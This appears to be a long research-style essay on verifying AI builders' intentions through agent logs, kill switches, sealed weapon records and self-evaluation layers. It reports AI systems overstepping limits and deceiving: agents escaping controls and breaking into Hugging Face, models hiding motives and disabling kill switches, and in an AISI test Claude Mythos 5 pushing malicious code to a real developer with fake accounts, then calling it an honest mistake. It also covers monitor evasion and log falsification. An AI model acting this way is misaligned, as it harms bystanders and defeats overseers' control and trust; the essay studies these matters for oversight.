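An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept no such record, and the other three kept only a log that the framework wrote about itself.

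The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Records can also be incomplete without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, another coding harness, expects one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs in one group of tests. So an outsider who finds a gap can't assume the builder was hiding something.

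Careful reading helped less than one might hope. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked readers to judge both the altered and the original versions:

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Originals it wrongly called altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority | 37% | 10% |

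A second record, made by a separate program outside the harness's control, worked much better. It included all messages to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The harness couldn't avoid this program, because it had to call the model and act on the computer to do its work. In a test with comparison rules fixed beforehand, comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

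They also tried to defeat their method. A model that knew the rules got 35 fabrications past the check by repeating genuine sentences from the record. After a one-line repair to a stricter version of the check, all 50 attempts in the next round failed, though that version wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records in one format. In another experiment, the harness told the model that a failed software test had passed, so both records of the conversation contained the same false result. The computer's own report of how the test process ended revealed the falsehood in all 11 cases.

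These are strong results for short coding tasks, none longer than seven minutes. But the important assumption for judging a builder's purpose is that whoever runs the second program is honest. A criminal group that ran it could rewrite both records. Dai and colleagues suggest checking the operator's records against the model provider's copy, and found that the provider's copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs matched their own exactly. If a group runs a downloaded model on its own computers, however, no provider has a copy.

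### Reading purpose from a log

Even a complete and accurate log may leave the builder's purpose unclear, because individual actions are often ambiguous. To interpret the log entry "Found an open port on the mail server", a reader needs to know who owns the server and whether the owner agreed to the test. That agreement may be recorded only in a contract.

A log can also accurately record a lie. When the attackers in the espionage campaign told Claude that they were doing defensive testing, a faithful log would have contained that claim word for word. Approvals have a similar weakness. Zhao notes that a confirmation in an agent's chat window shows only that the software recorded a click under somebody's account. Even a properly authorised approval doesn't show what the approver understood.

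Longer records can reveal more. If an agent breaks into forty networks, copies customer data from each and never reports a vulnerability to an owner, an innocent explanation becomes hard to believe. The Cairn panels were informative for this reason, but their operators had exposed them by mistake. A criminal group that controls access to its log will not willingly share entries like these.

### Why malign operators keep logs

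Criminals have ordinary business reasons to keep records. A group whose agent fails halfway through a break-in needs to find the bug, and a group that rents its agent to others needs to know how much to charge. A group's leaders may also want to check whether members are stealing from it, and they might even prefer a tamper-evident log because they have good reason to distrust those members.

Attack software can include an activity log. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes NeuroSploit, an automated tool that tests networks by attacking them and keeps a hash-chained log of its actions. An intruder running the same software would get the same kind of log. Armed forces also routinely record the attacks they carry out by remote control, as Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible*.

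An outsider should therefore ask who can read the log, how soon, and whether the builder can switch it off. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the party keeping the log is untrusted, so they rely on auditors to challenge it to prove that particular entries are still there and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. If nobody makes these challenges, the builder can alter the log with little risk of being caught.

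A log also deters dishonest builders less if the outsider reads it late. In the earlier example, trust was worth 10 units, a dishonest builder lost 3 by keeping a log, and a 0.6 chance of losing another 20 was enough to deter it from keeping one. Now suppose the outsider reads the log only once a year, and half of the dishonest builders disappear before then. The chance of the penalty falls to 0.3 and the expected loss to 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9. This is less than trust is worth, so dishonest builders accept the log too.

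A builder who can pause the log during a break-in faces even less risk, and its cost falls back towards 3. The outsider could demand a new hash every minute and treat a missing one as a warning. But the builder could keep sending harmless entries from one copy of the agent while an unlogged copy did the break-in, so the outsider also needs to know what software is running, which hardware attestation tries to establish. A legal duty to keep logs does not settle what they prove. Zhao observes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events, but that the Act does not say which records would prove a given claim.

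### Sealed records for weapons

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed measures meant to give outsiders access to reliable records without exposing military secrets. The treaty they considered would ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves but allow ones that people operate remotely. The same armed drone could operate either way, and converting it might mean changing one software setting.

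Inspecting the software wouldn't solve this. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) pointed out that even well-documented code can be hard to interpret, and that a state might deliberately obscure it. A state could also pass an inspection and then install a different version. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking after each attack whether a person had authorised it.

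The operator's console would save the video and other data that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A device called a glass box, with hardware and software open to everyone, would store only a hash of the record and the time of the command to attack.

The console would send the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which would separately record when the weapon fired. If the console's box recorded a command at 14:03:07, the command could have caused a shot that the weapon's box recorded at 14:03:09, but not one recorded before the command. Inspectors from an international organisation would visit periodically to collect the hashes and check that the boxes worked. If someone later questioned an attack, the state would hand over its record,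 and the organisation would recalculate the hash to see whether it matched the one collected.

The scheme protects secrets fairly well. The hashes would reveal nothing useful about tactics, even if someone stole them, and the state would open its records only for an inquiry or perhaps a few random checks. The security firm could similarly lodge hashes with an auditor and open the entries about a client only after a complaint, which would make openness easier for an honest firm. A state could still refuse to open a record on grounds of secrecy, so the treaty would have to specify the consequences of refusing.

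Delay is a harder problem. Altmann suggests waiting until the information no longer matters to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. An inquiry that late might still deter violations, but it would not warn a neighbour in time to respond. Neighbours might most want reassurance before a war begins, when an army that has never used its weapons would have no attack records.

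Sealing the record immediately would prevent a state from inventing a story after an inquiry started, so the state would have to prepare any false record before the attack. The glass box would seal whatever data it received, so a state could feed it a generated video of an operator's hands. A state could also avoid forgery by having a soldier press a button for every target the software chose, which would produce a genuine record of a human decision that was only a formality.

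Gubrud and Altmann anticipated part of this. They would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. They also admitted that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person, and claimed only that the evidence could be hard to forge. Gubrud thought the scheme should be "a sufficient deterrent", but Altmann's view ten years later, that possible ways of cheating still needed systematic study, seems more justified.

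Evidence that the state doesn't produce itself would help, as it does with AI agents. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes examining drones that crash or are shot down. Their flight logs and images may survive, and a drone with no way to receive remote commands was probably operating by itself. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and Kallenborn does not expect such examinations to settle every case.

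Even perfect records would show only that people controlled the attacks, and an invading army could produce such records as easily as an army defending its own territory.

No treaty yet puts the scheme into practice. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that negotiators had deleted a call for the effects of such weapons to be traceable and explainable. By summer the draft again contained requirements of this kind, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). But a state could meet a traceability requirement by keeping records that no outsider sees.

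Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the convention's 128 member states failed in November to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and states instead agreed to work on an instrument with no settled legal status. Altmann had suggested that states could start using sealed records without a treaty if a trusted intermediary held the hashes. Joining voluntarily could be more informative than obeying a universal rule, because a state that planned to let its weapons choose their own targets would have more reason to stay out.

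## What does a kill switch say about the people who built it?

People add a kill switch when they want to be able to stop something they have started. Armies and criminals want this as much as hospitals do, and some of the best-documented kill switches are in weapons.

### Weapons with limits

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Security researchers discovered it in 2010 and later worked out that it damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed while showing staff normal readings. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially acknowledged it.

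Whoever built Stuxnet took care to limit it. Analysts at the security company Symantec found that it checked each industrial control system it reached and left the machinery alone unless the setup matched its target. One attack routine needed at least 33 motor drives from two particular manufacturers, running at speeds that suited centrifuges. A copy on a USB stick erased itself after infecting three computers, and the worm was set to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. It still reached about 100,000 computers by the autumn of 2010, so the target check may well have spared some factories.

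Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, told *Smithsonian* magazine in 2012 that the worm looked as if Washington lawyers had written or supervised it. He had sat through many meetings where government lawyers reviewed covert operations, and knew that they try to limit harm to bystanders. His inference is reasonable, but secrecy could also explain the worm's limits, since a worm that disturbs only its target takes longer to discover.

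If Clarke was right, the limits are evidence about what kind of organisation built the worm. Suppose that half of all government cyberweapons had such limits and only one criminal worm in twenty did. Finding them would multiply the odds of a government author over a criminal one by ten. But it would not suggest that the worm was harmless, since any lawyers involved had approved a plan to wreck another country's machinery.

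The WannaCry ransomware had something closer to a kill switch. In May 2017 it encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals, and demanded payment to unlock them. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a web address made of a long string of meaningless letters, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the unowned address for about ten dollars while studying the malware, without knowing that this would stop most new copies from working.

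The malware's creators have never explained the check. They may have wanted an emergency brake, but Hutchins thought it was more likely a clumsy attempt to avoid being studied. Researchers often run malware on isolated computers that answer every web request, so an answer from an address that didn't exist would suggest that the malware was on one of those computers. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack. The check prevented a great deal of harm, but whatever its purpose, it is no reason to think better of the people who wrote it. It also failed on networks where the malware couldn't reach the address, and altered versions without the check soon appeared.

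Nuclear weapons have had coded locks, called permissive action links, since the 1960s. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons stationed in Europe, where allied forces had close access to the weapons. A crew without the code cannot arm the weapon, and later versions of the lock disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

The code locks on American nuclear weapons guard against thieves, rebellious officers and allies acting alone. Even an enemy benefits from this protection, and American officials discussed the locks publicly, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would install its own. But the locks don't restrain a president who has the codes, so a city within range is as exposed to a deliberate attack as it would be without them.

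An outsider may not know whether such a lock is in use. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that commanders had set a launch code on those missiles to eight zeros so that it would never delay a launch. The US Air Force denied this, and anyone who knew only that the missiles had a code could not have told who was right.

### Who can press it

So far, the builders or the governments they worked for have intended to keep control themselves. A kill switch can be better evidence of purpose if someone else holds it, because a builder with harmful plans then risks losing the system when the builder needs it most.

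| Who holds the switch | Cost to a malign builder | What accepting it shows | New danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator | Almost none, and the switch is useful | The operator wants control | An intruder or disloyal employee could press it |
| The vendor | It loses the system if the vendor notices misuse | Little, since the operator may just need the product or expect to go unnoticed | The vendor, or the vendor's government, could cut off honest users |
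| A neutral body | It could lose the system during an attack, if the body can see what is happening | The operator will let others stop it on agreed grounds | One mistake or stolen key could stop many systems at once |
| A rival | The intended victim could stop the attack | The operator probably doesn't plan to use this system against that rival | The rival could disable a defence and then attack |

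Operators control most existing kill switches for AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one that OpenAI set up after its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. Either arrangement would be useful to a criminal group. Neither works through a single button, because a powerful AI system runs across many computers.

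A vendor's kill switch works when the model runs on the vendor's own servers. A criminal group that rents such a model can lose access at any moment, but it can avoid that risk by downloading a model and running it itself. Honest customers can lose access too. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and that Indian developers lost access to them overnight. The developers had done nothing to provoke this. A foreign customer who accepts a vendor's switch is in effect accepting one that the vendor's government can use.

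A neutral body could hold a kill switch by licensing the chips that AI systems run on. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, so whoever issued the licences could stop any system by declining to renew its licence. The think tank suggested that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips had the mechanism, since a malign builder could otherwise buy chips without it. The licensing body would also need some way to learn what the chips were doing. If it couldn't tell an attack from ordinary work, it would renew everyone's licence, and a malign builder would risk nothing by applying.

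A kill switch held by a rival should be the most convincing kind, because the party that fears the system could turn it off. Almost nobody would agree to this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state's fleet of AI-controlled drones would be worth 40 units to it if the rival attacked, and being trusted by the rival is worth 10. If the state thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival would switch off the drones and then attack, the expected loss from giving the rival a switch is 0.3 × 40 = 12. That is more than the trust is worth, so even an honest state refuses. At 20% the expected loss is 8, and an honest state accepts. A state that planned to use the drones against the rival would refuse in both cases, because the switch would ruin its plan.

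The switch therefore separates honest states from dishonest ones only if the honest ones think the risk of betrayal is below 25%. States that think the risk is higher would refuse to hand over the switch whatever their intentions, and these are the states that most need the reassurance. A dishonest state could also hand over the switch for one fleet while hiding another.

A similar fear has affected nuclear locks. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007 that the United States had spent years secretly helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that any American technology in their warheads might contain a hidden kill switch. A switch that let Washington disable the arsenal would have reassured India a good deal, but it would also have left Pakistan's generals unable to rely on their weapons.

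### The H20 dispute

A similar argument broke out over commercial chips in 2025. In July the American government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it could resume sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways into the chip). The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have location tracking. It also cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

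On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied on the company's blog that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and wrote that they should not have any because hackers could exploit them. He also rejected a comparison with the software that lets people find or wipe a lost phone. The phone's owner chooses to use that software and controls it, whereas a switch in the chip would belong to somebody else.

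The distinction is a good one, but the denial couldn't settle the matter, because Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China and would have denied having a kill switch whether or not it had one. The Chinese authorities had mixed motives. They published no evidence of a backdoor, and they urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20 while trying to build up domestic chipmakers. An outsider can't tell how much of the alarm was sincere.

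Still, the alarm would have been reasonable if the H20 had contained a kill switch. An American official who worried that the Chinese army might train models on H20s would want a way to turn them off. A Chinese hospital using the chips would have to worry about that switch, and so would the Chinese army if it were using them only for defense. One design could not have satisfied both Washington and Nvidia's Chinese customers.

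### A vendor without a button

The Pentagon treated Anthropic, its vendor, as a threat even though the company had no kill switch. Anthropic's terms for military users of Claude prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. A supporting memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

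Anthropic answered that it couldn't. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the technical facts, which the government did not dispute:

- Anthropic supplies a finished model and cannot access it, alter it or shut it down once it is running on military systems.
- It cannot see what military users ask the model. A built-in monitor gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.
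- It cannot update a model in the way that companies update ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.
- The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March a Pentagon official declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later the same official wrote only about the risk from new versions of Claude. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the danger was a future model that Anthropic had deliberately poisoned.

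On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. It also held that the law Hegseth had used was aimed at covert sabotage, and that openly insisting on contract terms did not resemble this. It added that many suppliers of military software could slip unwanted functions into an update. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief supporting the government in the parallel case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

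That parallel case in the federal appeals court in Washington turned out differently. Hegseth had also relied on a second, broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which only the appeals court could review. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing one judge called the model "a fundamental black box" and another worried that it might not work as the government wanted. On 25 September those two judges upheld the designation and the third dissented.

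According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law as covering the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its function, even without a bad motive. They wrote that they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot go on using systems "trapped in amber". They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and so rejected the retaliation claim that the California court had accepted.

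Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant to cover subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that other technology firms now face the same risk.

The two courts were applying different definitions, and the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. But the majority's reasoning matters beyond American procurement. The judges in the majority assumed that the vendor had good intentions and still found that its influence was a security risk. On that view, a vendor can't reassure its customer by proving its good intentions, or even by giving up remote access, as long as the customer will need the next version.

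Outsiders might welcome the same influence. Someone who feared American autonomous weapons would have preferred the Pentagon to agree not to use Claude in them. But the agreement shouldn't have reassured them much, because Anthropic could neither detect nor stop a violation. To make the Pentagon's promise convincing, Anthropic would have needed the same powers the Pentagon accused it of having.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Constantin reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September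 that it had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. In June, a presidential memorandum barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

While the president was taking kill switches away from military vendors, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed making them compulsory for the largest commercial developers. They introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

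The bill covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could revise these definitions annually. Each company would have to be able to stop its system from running, cut off all users or only suspicious ones, and shut it down entirely. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

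The department could order a company to use these powers once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
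- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check by audit, inspection or other means. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to court. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and it would count as refused if the department did not reply within five days.

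Supporters of a mandatory kill switch argue that no law guarantees that developers can stop their own systems. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and the government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June, for which the Commerce Department had to rely awkwardly on an export law. It also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets, much as good brakes let people drive faster.

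Critics disagree about whether the switch would be too weak or too strong. Semafor notes that advanced models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable switches, any of which could defeat a shutdown order. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* dismisses the idea as science fiction that would make bad policy. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that businesses could suddenly lose systems they rely on, as the Indian developers did. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, asks whether the government is taking a power it could use on a whim.

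"On a whim" overstates officials' power, because the bill requires an incident and a proportionate response and gives companies a route to court. But three of the four kinds of incident require no damage, and officials would decide whether a model had concealed an intention, which researchers find hard to establish even with plenty of time. A company would also have to comply with an order before challenging it. Officials would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and they could require companies to be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version, which should ease some of the worry about continuity.

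The U.S. House of Representatives' official record lists the bill, H.R. 9917, as introduced. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Even if the bill became law, compliance would reveal little about what any developer wants, because it would be mandatory for every company above the thresholds. The law would not cover the criminal group with a downloaded model or an army that built a system for its own use, since neither sells access to it. The bill also mainly addresses AI systems that act against the wishes of the people in charge. If a developer and an operator both wanted a system to kill ten people and it did, the provision on deaths and damage would not apply, because the deaths would have been intended.

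## Can a system's own checks vouch for it?

A person has to decide when to press a kill switch, and an agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone notices a problem. A self-evaluation layer makes smaller decisions of the same kind automatically, which can make the system look to a customer as if it has a conscience.

### How the layer works

The layer has four parts:

- Written rules describe what the system may and may not do.
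- A judge reads a planned or finished action and estimates how likely it is to break a rule. The judge can be the agent's own model answering a separate question, a second model, or a classifier, which is usually a small model trained only to sort text into categories.
- A threshold sets how high that estimate must be before the layer steps in.
- A response follows when the estimate crosses the threshold. The layer may refuse the request, pause the agent, alert a person or pass the task to a weaker model.

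The threshold is hard to set because violations are rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, and 100 of them break a rule. A judge that catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be a real violation, and staff would probably soon stop reading them carefully. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the judge would miss more violations.

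One remedy is to screen with a judge that is cheap to run, then have a better judge recheck whatever it flags. If the better judge confirmed 90 of the 95 real violations and only 1% of the false alarms, staff would have 190 alarms to read, and nearly half would be real.

Anthropic searched its transcripts for cases like four earlier incidents, in which Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests because of a configuration error. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar ones the search would miss.

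A model might also judge its own work too leniently. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which models rated transcripts after being told that Claude had written them. The label raised the ratings from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, so favouritism seems a small problem in these newer models. An older model, Haiku 4.5, showed more of it. A judge that shares the agent's training may still share its blind spots, which this test didn't measure.

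### The same layer with different rules

The security firm's defence agent and the criminal group's intrusion agent could use identical code for their self-evaluation layers:

| Part | Defence agent | Intrusion agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Never touch a system without authorisation | Never touch a system outside the target list |
| What the judge consults | Addresses in the client's contract | Addresses the group has chosen to attack |
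| What the layer blocks | A scan that strays onto a neighbouring company's server | A scan that strays onto a neighbouring company's server |
| Who can change the list | The firm, with the client's signature | Anyone in the group |

An inspector who read only the code would find the same check of an address against a list. The rules might not help much either, because the group could copy the firm's rule word for word and call its list of victims "authorised systems".

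The origin of the list is much better evidence. If the builder can't add an address without confirmation from the network's owner, a criminal group will struggle to fill the list. The inspector would need to check with the owners, since the group could also forge their signatures.

The model's vendor often controls the rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Every Fable customer gets the same safeguards, so their presence is not evidence of any one customer's purpose. Passing the checks for Mythos or OpenAI's vetting for Daybreak is better evidence.

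The outer layer can greatly affect what a model will do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers normally get. In those tests, the model helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it refused malicious requests least often. Whoever runs a model can switch the outer layer off, and if the model was downloaded, the person running it may be the builder under suspicion.

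### Accuracy, cost and context

Classifiers can stop a large share of prohibited requests. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that 86% of 10,000 machine-written attempts to extract forbidden answers from an unprotected Claude model succeeded. Adding classifiers reduced this to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by about 0.4 percentage points. Models and attacks have changed a great deal since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical way around Fable's safeguards, but says the classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests.

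Safeguards can measurably lower a system's performance by blocking harmless work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, software blogger paddo (2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Accepting these lost sales may not be a reliable costly signal of a vendor's good intentions. A vendor with harmful plans could sell the restricted version and keep an unrestricted copy for itself. It would lose some sales, as an honest vendor would, but could still carry out its plans.

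Even an accurate judge may not have enough information to recognise harm. A judge given one task at a time could have approved every step of the espionage campaign Anthropic warned about. Giving it the whole conversation would help, as would comparing requests from the same account. But the judge, like someone reading a log, might still have no way to tell whether a network's owner had agreed to a security test.

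### The July 2026 incident

More context can mislead a judge if the agent wrote it. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows how. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well models could break into simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid the internet.

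AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, models took 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

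In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to get into its target by permitted means and began to look for software that the target might install. It chose a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to the project and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. It also tried to mislead AI coding assistants that might handle the change.

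An outside developer warned that the code was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again. It kept going until the run reached its length limit. The developer never accepted the change, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

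Because the classifiers were off, the incident doesn't show how well they work. The main check left inside the system was the model's own judgement of what it was allowed to do. Explicit limits didn't reliably stop the model either. In some of its instructions, AISI mistakenly put the network needed for the solution off limits, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack that network anyway in seven of ten such runs.

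### What the model said and what it did

During the worst run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In AISI's full analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it.

On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the test. For each version of the summary, they let the model continue the task in a simulation with no internet access, and separately asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

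With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer correctly more often than not, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than giving the model facts from which it could have inferred one.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would harm a real person. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

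The models often gave poor reasons for thinking the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the developer's project, although many real programmers keep one. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the developer must be part of it. This assumed that attacking the developer was the intended solution. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified supported carrying on.

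Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, whether or not its reasoning was sound. They lacked details of the training and describe their evidence for this cause as indirect. In its technical report on Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless actions to serve a user's goals, and that its internal workings indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive as it takes them. The model's misconduct is therefore unlikely to be due to ignorance alone.

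When a vendor asks an agent on stage whether it would attack a stranger's computer, the vendor learns how the agent answers questions. The agent could behave quite differently eight hours into a difficult task.

The results also give some support to self-evaluation layers. Given enough facts, Mythos 5 usually judged the attack correctly when asked, so a layer that asked it and enforced its answer could have stopped many of the attacks it went on to make. But the layer would have needed a source for those facts other than the agent. As Mythos 5 continued the task, it became more likely to call the developer simulated, and a judge that relied on its account could easily have accepted the mistake. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

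### When a model recognises a test

To measure how common this behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models several times on each of 100 simulated hacking challenges. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main kind of reason it gave when it didn't.

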